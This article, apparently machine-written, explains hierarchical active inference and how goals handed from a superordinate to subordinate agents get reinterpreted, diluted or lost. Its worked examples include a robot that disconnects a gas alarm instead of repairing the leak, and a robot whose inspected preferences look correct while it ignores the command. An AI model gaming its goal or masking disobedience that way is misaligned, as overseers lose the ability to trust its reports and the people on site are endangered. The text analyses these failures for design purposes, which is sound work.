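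When the goal changes, the agent recalculates its preferences at both levels and keeps everything else it has learned. The maze agent's level 2 gives the lower level a new C for each part of the journey, but Rangarajan and Rao's higher level selects a macro action, a stored set of moves learned earlier with the entry point as the goal. Their lower level plans for itself only once the agent is in the same macro state as the final goal, so until then it cannot weigh the subgoal against its own curiosity.

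Information about the lower level's difficulties also reaches the higher level. In a grid of five rooms, one room on the shortest route gave unreliable observations. Each macro state's score includes the ambiguity of the states inside it, so the higher level could plan around that room before the lower level reached it. When the noise was high enough, the agent took a longer route that avoided the room.

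### Reporting errors instead of arrivals

The maze agent's level 1 sends information up only when it has finished. In continuous models, which deal with quantities such as the angle of a joint, information flows up all the time. Priorelli and Stoianov (2024), in *Dynamic planning in hierarchical active inference*, describe the general scheme, in which each level sends predictions down and gets back the prediction error, which is the difference between those predictions and what the level below found. They also identify a prior over hidden states as the main link between levels in discrete-time models, and C plays that role in the maze.

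A master's thesis at Delft University of Technology applied the continuous scheme to simulated carts and a robot arm. In the controller that van Vucht (2021), in *Hierarchical Active Inference for Continuous Robot Control*, describes, each level m predicts the value of a variable v in the level below. The error is:

ε = v(m−1) − g(m)

where g(m) is the prediction. The agent adjusts its beliefs and its actions to reduce the sum of all the squared errors, each weighted by its precision. A variable between two levels therefore gets pulled from above by the prediction and from below by what is actually happening.

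Take a cart that should move to position 10 but hits an obstacle at position 6. The higher level predicts that the cart's target will be 10, and the lower level tries to bring the cart to that target. If both errors have equal weight and the higher level's goal is fixed, the target settles at 8, where it is 2 away from the goal above and 2 away from the cart below. The error has reached the higher level, but the target has also changed without anyone choosing 8 as a goal. (Different precisions would move it closer to 6 or 10.)

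In the thesis's simulation of several carts, the high-level objective depended on the carts reaching lower-level goals, and errors that the lower levels could not resolve moved up the hierarchy. The higher level can therefore detect a problem before the lower level finishes, which the maze agent's level 2 cannot do. But an error alone is not enough to determine whether the cart is stuck, slow or receiving bad sensor readings.

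The robot arm was harder to control. Its higher level had to turn a desired hand position into joint angles, and van Vucht tried several versions, including one with polar coordinates and another with joint constraints, with varying success. The main problem was that the arm did not settle properly when a higher level contained more independent states than the level below. Van Vucht concludes that higher levels should reduce information, because if a superordinate specifies too much, its subordinate may be unable to produce the combination. With a suitable model, the hierarchy could move the arm to desired positions and along a path.

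### Separate agents are a harder case

In each model so far, the levels belong to one agent and the same designers wrote or trained them all, which avoids several problems. The maze agent's level 2 chooses its targets from level 1's map, so the end of the left corridor is the same state for both levels. Level 2 can also write directly to level 1's C. Level 1 has no competing goal apart from gathering information, and the designers decide what it reports.

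None of this is guaranteed when the levels are separate agents. A company that runs a scheduling agent may buy its robots from another company, whose engineers have given them their own maps and preferences. The scheduler can then influence a robot only through the robot's Markov blanket, for example by sending it a message. The robot has to interpret the message and connect it to its own preferences. (Some designs specify formally how managing agents should fit together, which is a separate matter.)

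*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) divides the sensory and active states of each agent in a group into those that connect it to other members and those that connect it to the outside world. Under suitable conditions, the whole group can then be described as a single higher-level agent. This higher level differs from a scheduler because the group may count as an agent even if no member sets goals for the others.

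Few experiments use a separate agent at the higher level. Otoshi and Murata, in *Distributed Beamforming by Multi-Agent Active Inference*, point out that hierarchical active-inference models mostly deal with levels inside one individual. Their study, which is an exception, concerns mobile-phone base stations that aim radio beams at users and can interfere with each other.

In one design, each small base station has a lower-level agent that observes the data rate the station's users receive. The agent uses this to estimate the condition of the radio channel, then chooses the direction and power of the station's beam. A higher-level agent at a larger station receives these estimates. It predicts what state each lower-level agent should be in, given the interference between stations, and sends the prediction down as a prior over that agent's states. It can also decide which stations should transmit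 together.

The lower-level agents keep their own preferences, which the designers derive from an objective such as power efficiency. The higher-level agent has a similar preference, but for the performance of the whole system.

The message from above gives the lower agents a prediction of which states to expect, and they then control their beams to bring those states about. It is therefore partly a belief and partly an instruction. It does not replace the agents' own preferences, C. For example, if a station received a prediction that fits a wider beam but its own preference for power efficiency favoured a narrower one, its behaviour would depend on both.

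Otoshi and Murata simulated two base stations, each with four antennas, and one user device. The channel varied at random over 1,000 time steps. As a baseline, they ran the same stations without the higher-level link. Signal quality became high in both cases, but without the link it sometimes dropped again. This happened because each station reacted to small changes in the channel, and its new beam disturbed the other station, which reacted in turn. The link reduced these temporary drops. Results were similar when the stations switched between three devices every 300 steps.

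This is limited evidence that a higher-level agent can help to stabilise separate agents below it, since the paper shows the improvement only in plots of signal quality over time and doesn't give an average or count the drops. The cause is also uncertain, because the stations with the link had more information about each other than those in the baseline, and they might have done just as well if they had exchanged their estimates as equals. Otoshi and Murata leave cooperation between equal stations for future work. Their experiment also doesn't test obedience, because both levels prefer good transmission and the higher-level agent never requires a station to give up something it prefers.

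### Where the cycle breaks

The cycle can fail even if the lower level pursues the subgoal it was given, for example when it cannot reach that subgoal. The maze agent has a message for arrival but none for failure. If someone blocked the left corridor after training, level 1 would probably follow its trail as far as the barrier and stay near it. Level 1's free energy would never reach the threshold, so level 2 would receive no message and would not choose another corridor. The experiments kept all the corridors open, so they do not show how often this would happen.

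A designer could add a time limit after which level 1 would have to report failure, but the limit would need to be long enough for slow trips that succeed. The error signals in the Delft thesis give an earlier warning, but as the cart example shows, the levels may settle on a compromise that achieves neither the original goal nor a useful alternative. Whether a partial result is acceptable depends on the task, since a cart that stops a little short may still be useful but a parcel left halfway to the dock is not.

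Reports can also arrive late or not at all. When Van de Maele and colleagues blocked all messages from level 1 to level 2, the agent kept choosing the centre corridor. It went to the junction at the bottom of the maze to check where it was, but this didn't help. Although level 1 could work out the agent's location, level 2 received no report that the trip was over, so it kept working from outdated information and never set a new goal.

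A delay does less damage than a lost message if the world changes slowly. In Otoshi and Murata's simulation, a proportion ρ of the radio signal's strength at each step carries over from the previous step, and the rest is random. After k steps, the correlation with the original value is ρᵏ. If ρ is 0.95, the correlation is 0.60 after ten steps and 0.21 after thirty. A station could learn little about its present channel from a prediction based on a report that old, and trusting the prediction too much could do harm. Otoshi and Murata expect communication between levels to be slower than between equals, because it sends whole distributions instead of single settings. Their simulations do not vary the delay.

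The superordinate may also have a wrong model of what its subordinates can do. Rangarajan and Rao found an example inside a single agent when they made its observations less reliable. When 20% of observations pointed to a neighbouring square, the agent still formed sensible macro states. At 80%, the macro states broke into scattered pieces and the agent struggled to learn good macro actions. It got stuck near walls or went in circles at the boundaries between macro states. The higher level could still plan a route from one region to the next, but the lower level couldn't reliably carry it out.

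With separate agents, the superordinate usually has to rely on a subordinate's reports to learn what it can do. Suppose the scheduler has recorded 19 arrivals in the robot's 20 attempts to reach the dock, and so estimates its chance of success at 95%. Then the ramp to the dock becomes too slippery to use. After ten failures in a row, the estimate is still 63%, so the scheduler may keep sending parcels that way. If the robot reports only its arrivals, as the maze agent's level 1 does, the estimate stays at 95%.

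## How a preference changes meaning between levels

Even an accurate report of success can mislead a superordinate if success means different things at the two levels. The scheduler represents the warehouse as jobs and deliveries, while the robot's model contains positions, turns and camera readings. To pass a preference down, a designer or a program has to translate it from the scheduler's variables into the robot's. The subordinate may then carry out the translated preference exactly and still not satisfy the superordinate's original preference. This failure, called reinterpretation, can happen even when every message arrives and every part works.

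### One description, many outcomes

Higher-level descriptions are usually coarser than lower-level ones. For example, a controller at an industrial site might distinguish only "safe" from "unsafe" and assign "safe" a preferred probability of 0.9. The maintenance robot below it distinguishes ten conditions, nine of which count as safe, including normal operation and a complete shutdown. The controller's preference fixes the total probability of the nine safe conditions but not how to divide it among them.

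An even split gives each of the nine safe conditions a probability of 0.1, the same as the unsafe one. If the robot can bring about any of the ten with certainty, and ambiguity is the same for all of them, they all get the same score, so the robot has no reason to avoid the unsafe condition. With ten safe conditions instead of nine, the unsafe one would get the best score.

The translation could instead keep the 9-to-1 ratio between each safe condition and the unsafe one. After rescaling, each safe condition has a probability of about 0.110 and the unsafe one 0.012, so the robot avoids it. But this raises the total for the safe conditions from 0.9 to 0.988. Because the two groups differ in size, no translation that treats the nine safe conditions alike can preserve both the total and the ratio. The ratio matters more if the robot always takes the plan with the best score. If it picks plans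 at random in proportion to exp(−G), the total is more important.

Neither version distinguishes normal operation from a shutdown. The controller's designers may care a great deal about the difference, but they can't express it in the controller's two categories.

A simulation in *Active Inference: Demystified and Compared*, a 2021 paper by Noor Sajid and three co-authors, shows how loosely a preference can constrain behaviour. The agent moves around a frozen lake of nine squares. It knows that one of two squares holds a frisbee and the other a hole, but not which is which. Agents that preferred only to get the frisbee scored 99.5 out of 100 on average and took about three moves, while agents that preferred only to avoid the hole scored zero. Since either square might contain the hole, they stayed away from both until they reached the limit of 15 moves. A designer who wanted the frisbee but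 specified only a preference for avoiding the hole would get an agent that satisfies that preference without fetching the frisbee.

### The silent alarm

A further difficulty is that superordinates often care about hidden states, while the standard C covers observations. A designer can translate a preference over states into one over observations by using A, the part of the model that gives the probability of each observation in each state:

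P(o | C) = Σ P(o | s) P(s | C)

The sum runs over all states. It is the usual formula for predicting observations, except that it starts from preferred states instead of expected ones.

At the industrial site, the robot can't observe safety directly, but it can hear an alarm. The alarm is silent with probability 0.95 if the site is safe and 0.2 if it is not. The controller's preference of 0.9 for a safe site therefore becomes a preference of 0.875 for silence (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2).

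Now the site has a gas leak, and the robot knows it. The robot can repair the leak, which will certainly make the site safe, or disconnect the alarm, which will certainly make it silent. It expects to learn nothing about the site's safety from either plan, so only the preference for silence affects the scores:

G(repair) = − 0.95 ln 0.875 − 0.05 ln 0.125 = 0.231

G(disconnect) = − ln 0.875 = 0.134

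The robot chooses the plan with the lower score, so it disconnects the alarm. That plan scores lower because a disconnected alarm is always silent, while a repaired site would still produce a false alarm 5% of the time. If the robot instead picked each plan with probability proportional to exp(−G), it would disconnect the alarm about 52% of the time.

Changing the strength of the preference doesn't solve the problem, because disconnecting the alarm scores better than the repair whenever the preference for silence is above one half. The robot would choose the repair only if it preferred that the alarm ring.

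The mismatch also looks small if it is measured over alarm readings rather than the actual state of the site. When the robot always disconnects the alarm, the divergence between the readings it produces and those in its C is only 0.13 nats. But the site is then never safe, and the divergence between its state and the controller's intention is 2.3 nats.

The arithmetic of the translation was correct, but it relied on a link between safety and silence that holds only while the alarm is connected, and the robot can disconnect it. A designer could add a second observation, such as a light that shows whether the alarm has power, and give "light on" a preference of 0.99. The robot would then incur an extra penalty of 4.6 nats for disconnecting the alarm. This works as long as the robot can't also tamper with the light or muffle the alarm.

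### Keeping the preference over states

The designer could also leave the controller's preference as it is, over states. The robot then scores its plans by risk over states plus ambiguity, which reverses its choice:

| Plan | G with a preference over alarm readings | G with a preference over safety |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the leak | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Disconnect the alarm | 0.13 | 2.30 |

Disconnecting the alarm no longer helps, because the robot expects the site to remain unsafe. But the strength of the preference now matters. If the controller preferred safety with a probability below about 0.55, the robot would still disconnect the alarm, because a disconnected alarm has no ambiguity.

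This solution depends on the robot's own model of how states cause observations. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) describes the generative model as a more or less accurate replica of the environment. The agent has only this model and its observations to work with, so "safe" means whatever state has that label in the robot's model.

A robot can wrongly conclude that a site is safe if its model has no state for "alarm disconnected". Suppose someone else disconnects the alarm while the robot is 90% sure that there is a leak. The robot interprets the silence as if the alarm were working, so each silent reading multiplies the odds that the site is safe by 0.95 / 0.2, or 4.75. After three readings, if it treats them as independent, its probability that the site is safe has risen from 10% to 92%, and it may stop looking for the leak. A robot that knew about the disconnection would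 still be at 10%, because a disconnected alarm is silent whether or not there is a leak.

If its model is fixed, the mistaken robot has no reason to disconnect the alarm itself, since it doesn't expect this to make the site safe. That could change if it learns the effects of its actions from experience. Each time it disconnected the alarm, it would infer that the site had become safe, and it could learn that disconnecting the alarm makes the site safe. This follows from how such agents update their beliefs, but it is not an experimental result.

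Learning should arguably reduce the problem, but only if the agent's model includes the right hidden states. A passage in the web post *refinement of active inference agency ontology* claims that agents that minimise expected free energy as they learn will develop precise mappings between hidden states and outcomes. But a robot could model very precisely when the alarm rings and still have no state that corresponds to what the controller means by "safe".

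*Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) proposes making an agent's preferences over outcomes depend on the state it infers. For example, the robot could prefer silence only when it infers that the alarm is working. This would remove the reward for disconnecting the alarm, but the robot would still need a model that can distinguish a working alarm from a disconnected one.

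When the levels are separate agents, one advantage of preferences over observations is that the superordinate can often check a reading for itself. But it may have no access to the subordinate's beliefs about hidden states, and it may not know which of the subordinate's internal states means "safe", or whether any does.

### A destination or a whole path

Even if both levels agree on the states, the superordinate still has to decide how much of the route to specify. In the grid experiment by Torresan and colleagues, some agents get a path of intermediate goals and others get only the destination. The agents have four moves to cross the grid from one corner to the opposite one. They always know where they are, but have to learn what their moves do. Of the 256 possible sequences of moves, six reach the goal.

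The soft preferences spread probability across the squares according to their distance from the target. The study measured how many agents reached the goal in each episode, how they scored their plans and how well they learned the effects of their moves.

| Preference | Success | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with a path | All agents from episode 8 onwards | Settled on one |
| Soft, with a path | Usually all agents, with occasional failures even after episode 17 | Settled on one |
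| Soft, destination only | On the goal square for 15% of time steps | Found all six |
| Hard, destination only | On the goal square for 14.2% of time steps | Found all six |

An agent can be on the goal square only in the last of an episode's five time steps, so the figures in the last two rows can be at most 20%. They correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes.

Specifying a path leaves the subordinate little room to reinterpret the goal, but the superordinate has to know the lower-level map well enough to choose a good path. The subordinate also ends up knowing less about the alternatives. Torresan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the agents given only a destination might cope better if a route were blocked. A superordinate should therefore specify a path when it has a reliable map and the environment is stable, and a destination when the subordinate is likely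 to know the terrain better.

If the higher level specifies a path, the results favour hard targets. An agent in this grid always knows which square it is on, so no route can match a preference spread over several squares. As a result, the risk scores of the soft-path agents did not clearly separate successful plans from failures. These agents usually reached the goal anyway, because they added up the probabilities of all the plans that began with each move and took the move with the highest total. A subordinate that followed its single most probable plan might have done worse with the same preference.

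The study can't show whether a preference keeps its meaning when translated into observations, because its agents observed their states directly and had preferences over those states. Torresan and colleagues leave preferences over observations to future work.

### Instructions in ordinary language

People seldom state their preferences as probability distributions, so a system that takes instructions from them needs another layer of translation. A patent granted to VERSES AI covers one approach. The system that Petersen, Heins and colleagues (2025), in *Method and system for specifying an active inference based agent using natural language*, describe has three main stages:

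1. A user describes things in the agent's environment in ordinary language.
2. A large language model, or other software, turns the description into vectors and stores them in a graph. The graph follows the rules of the Spatial Web's modelling language, which specify what type of thing each entry is and how it relates to others.
3. The agent uses a model whose parameters map these entries, scores its plans by expected free energy, and controls a device.

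(*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, from 2025, proposes natural language as the means of setting both beliefs and preferences in a hierarchy of agents.)

The patent's main claim doesn't specify how accurate the translation must be or include a step in which the user checks the result. Published tests of how accurately software turns a person's stated preference into an active-inference agent's parameters are hard to find, so the reliability of the translation is an open question.

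Even a short instruction leaves the translator with many decisions. "Keep the site safe, and preferably quiet" gives no probabilities and doesn't list which conditions count as safe. "Quiet" could refer to the alarm or to the machinery. The translator also has to decide whether each preference should be over states or observations. In the alarm example, that choice determines whether the robot repairs the leak.

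Small differences in wording could matter too. Both 0.6 and 0.8 are reasonable readings of "preferably the dock", but the warehouse robot goes to the dock only at 0.8.

Researchers could test a translator by asking people for an instruction in words and, separately, for the distribution of outcomes they want. They could then run the agent on the translated instruction and measure the divergence between its outcomes and each person's distribution. Checking only whether the translator identified the right objects would miss most of the errors described above.

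### Learning a preference from examples

A higher-level agent can also convey a preference by demonstration. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from expert runs of simple control tasks. Given the current observation, the network predicts what the expert would observe next, and the agent uses this prediction as its preference.

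In the Mountain Car task, the agent must first back away from the goal, so a fixed preference for being near the goal discourages the necessary first move. In results averaged over 50 runs, agents with this preference learned little, while agents with the expert's preferences learned the task. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a fixed preference worked, but agents learned more slowly with it than with the expert's preferences.

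Learned preferences of this kind resemble Torresan and colleagues' paths, except that they are over observations and nobody has to write them by hand. However, agents trained with a simpler method, copying the expert's actions directly, did about as well in Mountain Car and better in CartPole.

A preference can also change meaning when an agent learns it from demonstrations, because this method does not separate what the expert wanted from what the expert happened to see. If expert engineers always worked with the alarm silent, a robot trained on their observations would learn to prefer silence.

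### When the subordinate learns its own preferences

Shin and colleagues train the preference first and then keep it fixed while the agent learns to act. In other designs, the preference keeps changing. The agent counts how often it observes each outcome and uses each outcome's share of the total as its preference for that outcome, so it comes to prefer whatever it observes most.

In the frozen-lake paper, the agents began with no preference between the frisbee and the hole. An agent that fell into the hole could not get out, so it observed the hole repeatedly and came to prefer it. In other runs, agents happened to find the frisbee repeatedly and came to prefer that. When agents learned about both the lake and their own preferences, they explored at first, but after five trials they went straight to the hole. *Demystified and Compared* counts such an agent as successful by the standards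 of active inference, because it behaves consistently and keeps itself in the states it expects, but a superordinate that wanted the frisbee would count it as a failure.

A follow-up, *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021), gave this ability to agents that learn from images. On a larger frozen lake that never changed, the agents developed increasingly precise preferences and stayed within a small area. When the map changed every 20 steps, they explored much more. In a three-dimensional room whose red and green floor tiles changed from time to time, the agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there.

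Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of learning removes the designer's only clear way to control the agent. They advise against it where control matters, as in autonomous vehicles, and write that precise preferences would have to come from supervision there.

All these self-taught agents began with flat preferences, so the experiments don't test whether a preference set from above would last, but the counting rule indicates what would happen. A superordinate could express a 90% preference for a silent alarm as 9 counts for "silent" and 1 for "ringing". If each reading adds one count, eight rings in a row would reduce the preference to 50%. With 90 and 10 counts, the preference would also start at 90%, but it would take 80 rings to reduce it to 50%. The superordinate therefore has to set both the preference and how strongly it resists change from experience.

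The subordinate's own actions also affect what it counts. If the robot starts with counts of 9 for silence and 1 for the alarm, then disconnects the alarm, it will hear only silence, and after 90 readings its preference for silence will be 99%. The robot's misreading of the command has become part of its preferences, and reconnecting the alarm would not remove it. To prevent this, the superordinate can switch off preference learning or regularly reset the counts.

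## How a preference weakens or strengthens along the chain

A subordinate may already have preferences when a command arrives, either because its makers supplied them or because it learned them. It can then replace its own preference with the commanded one or combine the two. If it combines them, the result lies between the superordinate's preference and its own. In a chain of several levels, each agent passes its compromise to the next, so small adjustments can add up to a large change even if no agent misreads its command.

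### Adding a command to an existing preference

The size of the change depends on how the subordinate combines preferences, and active inference doesn't prescribe a method. One simple method is to add the logarithm of the handed-down preference to the logarithm of the subordinate's own and rescale the result, which amounts to multiplying the two distributions. When both are bell curves, so is the product. Its precision is the sum of the two precisions, and its centre, or target, is the average of the two targets, weighted by precision. For the agent at level i:

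m_i = w_i m_(i−1) + (1 − w_i) b_i

Here m_(i−1) is the target from above, b_i is the agent's own target, and w_i is the handed-down precision divided by the total.

Suppose an operator wants a cart to stop 10 metres along a track. The instruction passes through a site agent and a scheduler to the cart's controller, all three of which would prefer the cart to stay at its charger, at 0 metres. If the handed-down preference has four times the precision of the agent's own at every level, w is 0.8 each time, so the site agent's target is 8 metres, the scheduler's is 6.4 and the controller's is 5.12.

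Substituting each level's formula into the next gives the original target a weight of w_1 × w_2 × … × w_n after n levels, and the subordinates' own targets share the rest. If every weight is 0.8, the original target's weight is 0.512 after three levels and 0.107 after ten. In the three-level case, the controller's target has a weight of 0.2, the scheduler's 0.16 and the site agent's 0.128, because each level below an agent dilutes that agent's target just as it dilutes the operator's.

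When preferences are bell curves, combining them can only move the target part of the way, but a preference between two outcomes can reverse. With two outcomes, the additive rule multiplies the odds. If the operator prefers the dock to the shelf with a probability of 0.7, and each of three subordinates mildly prefers the shelf at 0.6, the preference for the dock falls to 0.61, then 0.51, then 0.41. The last agent favours the shelf, although no subordinate's own preference was as strong as the operator's.

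### More confident and further from the target

In the cart example, w stays at 0.8 only if each agent resets the precision of its combined preference to the operator's original value before passing it on. An agent that followed the additive rule fully would pass on the total precision instead. Suppose the operator's target of 10 has a precision of 4, and each subordinate adds its own target of 0 with a precision of 1. The last column of the table shows how far outcomes would diverge from the operator's intention if they matched the preference at each level.

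| Level | Target | Precision | Weight of original target | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Site agent | 8 | 5 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| Scheduler | 6.67 | 6 | 0.67 | 22.3 |
| Cart's controller | 5.71 | 7 | 0.57 | 36.8 |

The preference becomes more precise at every level while its target moves further from the one the operator chose. At the last level, the operator's target of 10 metres is more than eleven standard deviations from the controller's. An operator who checked only the controller's precision would be reassured, but the precision of a goal is no evidence that it was passed down accurately.

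Adding precisions makes sense when independent sources provide evidence about the same quantity, such as two sensors measuring the same distance. But the scheduler's preference for keeping the cart near its charger is not evidence about where the operator wants the cart. The additive rule produces extra confidence because it counts that preference as evidence.

The weights in this version are 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7, and their product is 4/7. The order of the agents therefore makes no difference, and a single subordinate with a precision of 3 would have the same effect as three with a precision of 1. The dilution here depends on the total strength of the subordinates' own preferences, so adding a level weakens the command only if the agent at that level has preferences of its own.

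The subordinates also have to lean in the same direction. If their own targets were 0, 10 and 20, the differences would cancel out and the controller's target would be exactly 10. But agents are likely to lean the same way when one company makes them all or trains them on the same data.

An operator who knows the subordinates' preferences can compensate for them by asking for 17.5 metres, which would bring the controller's target to 10. But if an engineer later removed the site agent and the scheduler, the same command would send the cart to 14. Raising the precision of the command is safer, but getting the target to 9.5 takes a precision of 57, and a command that strong leaves the subordinates little ability to shift the target when there is good reason to.

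### Where a subordinate's own preferences come from

Lower-level agents often have a good reason to hold preferences that differ from those set above them. Murray-Smith and colleagues discuss a person and a computer that each have preferences. These should be aligned, because the system is normally meant to help the user, but they need not be identical. A vehicle, for example, has to keep itself stable, which its driver may not be thinking about. If the driver wants to take a bend at 60 km/h and the stability system prefers 40 km/h with three times the precision, the additive rule gives 45 km/h, a dilution of the driver's preference that the driver will probably welcome.

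A subordinate may also have preferences on behalf of other people, as a courteous self-driving car does, or a preference for saving energy. Preferences can also differ because of timescale. In teaching, for example, Murray-Smith and colleagues note that a learner may have to put up with something unpleasant now for a much later benefit. An automated instructor needs preferences that work within a single lesson, and these can look unlike the long-term goal they serve. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments, and they list how to combine individual preferences into general ones as an unsolved problem.

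Averaging is sometimes a bad way to settle differences between preferences. If a driver wants to pass two metres to the left of an obstacle and the car prefers to pass two metres to the right, the product of the two bell curves is centred on the obstacle.

Habits and learning add further preferences, which may be out of date. A robot that has taken parcels to the shelf for a year may have a strong habit, E, of using that route. If it learns its preferences by counting outcomes, it may also have a strong preference for seeing parcels on the shelf. A new command to use the dock has to compete with both. Both developed because the robot carried out the old command well, and they may now be the main obstacle to the superordinate's new one.

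A subordinate's own preferences can also change in strength from hour to hour. The simulated agent in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) can rewrite its preference scores for food and water based on its estimates of its own hunger and thirst. If a cart did the same with its battery, a low charge might raise the precision of its preference for the charger from 1 to 16. The weight of a command with a precision of 4 would then fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and a commanded target of 10 metres would become 2 metres instead of 8.

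The same work examines another way to give an urgent need priority, in which the agent makes the signal about the need more reliable and leaves its preferences unchanged. This affects what the agent infers about its condition, how it evaluates plans and what it learns, whereas rewriting C affects only the part of planning that concerns preferences. The difference matters when a superordinate tries to find out why a command has lost its effect, because inspecting C would reveal rewritten preferences but not a change in the signal.

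### Sharpening and flattening

A preference can also grow stronger or weaker without any competition. Raising its probabilities to a power above one and rescaling them sharpens it, and a power below one flattens it. The powers multiply along the chain, so three levels that each square the probabilities together raise them to the eighth power. The table shows how a preference that starts at 0.7 for one of two outcomes changes along the chain.

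| What each level does | Start | After 1 level | After 2 levels | After 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares the probabilities | 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.967 | 0.999 |
| Takes their square roots | 0.7 | 0.604 | 0.553 | 0.526 |

Neither process changes which outcome the agent likes best. If each plan's outcome is certain, an agent that cares only about preferred outcomes and always picks the best plan would make the same choice throughout. The strength matters when the preference competes with something else, such as curiosity. For example, the warehouse robot needs a preference above 2/3 to ignore its side corridor, so it would obey at 0.7 but not at 0.604.

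Sharpening does more damage when the superordinate wants a mixture. Suppose it wants parcels split 50/30/20 among three docks, and each robot chooses a dock at random in the proportions it receives from above. After two levels of squaring, the split is about 87/11/2, even though every agent kept the docks in the right order.

Sharpening can offset part of the dilution. In the cart example, if each subordinate doubled the precision of the command before adding its own preference, the controller's target would be 8.2 metres instead of 5.71. That is closer to the operator's target, but the controller's precision on it would be 39, nearly ten times what the operator specified.

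In the scheme of Pezzulo and his co-authors, a goal from the top could gain or lose strength more than once on the way down, because context sets the precision of goals separately at each of three levels. The lowest level deals with immediate drives and opportunities for action, the middle one with general rules and the highest with particular occasions. For example, someone looking at a dessert trolley may be hungry (lowest), believe that they are on a diet (middle) and remember that it is their birthday (highest).

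The paper doesn't measure how much of a goal is preserved along the chain. Designers of artificial agents also have little guidance on how sharp a preference should be at each step. Torresan and colleagues remark that even how to specify a single agent's preferences has received hardly any attention.

### Adding or overwriting

All the dilution figures above assume that subordinates add preferences together. According to *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, the higher levels of a single agent influence the lower ones without replacing them, and the balance between levels depends on precision. This gives the additive rule some support but doesn't establish it, because many other rules would also give more weight to the more precise preference.

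In working simulations, the higher level often simply sets the lower level's preferences, as in the maze agent described earlier. A more recent example is *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026), in which an agent learns the abstract structure of a task and applies it in new environments. Its higher level has only one action, "move to the next goal in the sequence". A learned mapping turns this into a specific location, which the lower level then prefers to reach.

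If every agent in the cart example overwrote its own target with the one from above, the controller would receive 10 metres with a precision of 4, and the preference would not be diluted in this way, however long the chain. Errors in translating a goal from one level's terms to another's could still accumulate. The agents would also lose the preferences that protected them. A cart whose only preference is to be at 10 metres has no reason to keep its battery charged except to get there.

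A designer could overwrite one part of C and leave the rest. The superordinate might control the robot's preferences about parcels while the robot keeps its own preferences about its battery. The handed-down preference then stays intact, but it can still lose when the robot compares its plans. Say the robot prefers the dock at 0.8 and a healthy battery at 0.9, and neither plan would teach it anything. The trip to the dock would drain the battery and the trip to the shelf would not:

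G(dock) = − ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 = 2.53

G(shelf) = − ln 0.2 − ln 0.9 = 1.71

The shelf has the lower score, so the robot goes there. A superordinate that inspected the robot's preferences about parcels would find them exactly as it had written them.

### When following a command takes too much processing

A subordinate with no objection to a command may still lack the capacity to follow it. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, study agents that have default probabilities for their actions and can depart from them only by a limited amount. The agent chooses the probabilities P that maximise its expected utility U, provided that the average divergence between P and the defaults, q, stays below a fixed bound. In situation x, the best it can do is to take action a with probability

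P(a | x) ∝ q(a) exp( β U(a, x) )

A tighter bound means a smaller β. At β = 0 the agent ignores the situation and follows its defaults, and as β grows it approaches perfect rationality. The formula resembles the one an active-inference agent uses to weigh its habits against expected free energy, but Gottwald and Braun's framework differs from active inference in its interpretation and some of its mathematics.

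The bound limits how far a command can change an agent's behavior. Suppose a robot goes to the dock 20% of the time by default, and a command makes the dock the only useful destination. To obey every time, the robot would have to depart from its defaults by 1.61 nats. If the bound is 0.5 nats, it can go to the dock at most 66% of the time.

Better defaults would let the robot obey more often. Gottwald and Braun show that the best defaults for a limited agent match its average behaviour across all the situations it meets. If commands to use the dock and the shelf are equally common, the robot should start from 50/50, and the same 0.5 nats would then let it obey about 95% of the time. If the command were always the same, the robot could make it the default and obey without further processing. Instructions that change often are therefore harder for a limited subordinate to follow than instructions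 that stay the same.

In Gottwald and Braun's hierarchies, an upper unit can influence a lower one by sending it information to process or by selecting which set of defaults it starts from. Limited capacity in the lower unit weakens the influence of information and strengthens the influence of defaults. A unit with no capacity ignores all the information it is sent but follows its defaults exactly. A more capable unit can depart from its defaults whenever its utility function favours something else. This suggests that an upper unit should set the defaults of simple lower units, and that doing so will give it less control as they become more capable.

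Gottwald and Braun calculated the best performance that different arrangements of units could achieve. For a wide range of objectives and limits, the best arrangements generally had specialists at the bottom and coordinators above them. All the units served the same utility function, and the comparison measured how well the whole system did its task, so it doesn't show that hierarchies are good at preserving a preference that their members don't share.

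Errors also accumulate when each level learns of the command only from the level above. If there are two possible commands and each level has a 95% chance of passing on the one it received, the right command reaches the third level 86% of the time. Lower levels cannot recover the lost information unless they have another source for what the superordinate wanted.

### Control loss in firms

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies since the 1960s. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Williamson asked why firms don't grow without limit. He defined control as the fraction, α, of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If α is the same at every step, a firm with n levels carries out αⁿ⁻¹ of the intentions at the top. This is the same product of weights as in the cart example.

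Part of his evidence came from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or picture from one to the next. In one, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognisable cat. Participants often believed they had left out only unimportant details.

In Williamson's model, each manager supervises s people, so an extra level multiplies the number of production workers by s but output by only αs. Wages rise towards the top, and at some point another level costs more than it brings in. For example, suppose each production worker earns 0.3 of the value they would produce under perfect control, and each manager supervises five people and earns 1.5 times as much as each of them. The most profitable firm then has eight levels if α is 0.9 and four if α is 0.8.

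The control loss Williamson described has a different cause from the dilution in the cart example. Under the additive rule, a subordinate whose own target matches the command leaves it unchanged. Williamson argued that control loss would occur even if everyone had the same objectives, because messages lose detail and accuracy as they pass from person to person. Conflicting objectives would make the loss worse. In a chain of artificial agents, exact digital copying could remove much of the loss in transmission, but not the dilution from competing preferences.

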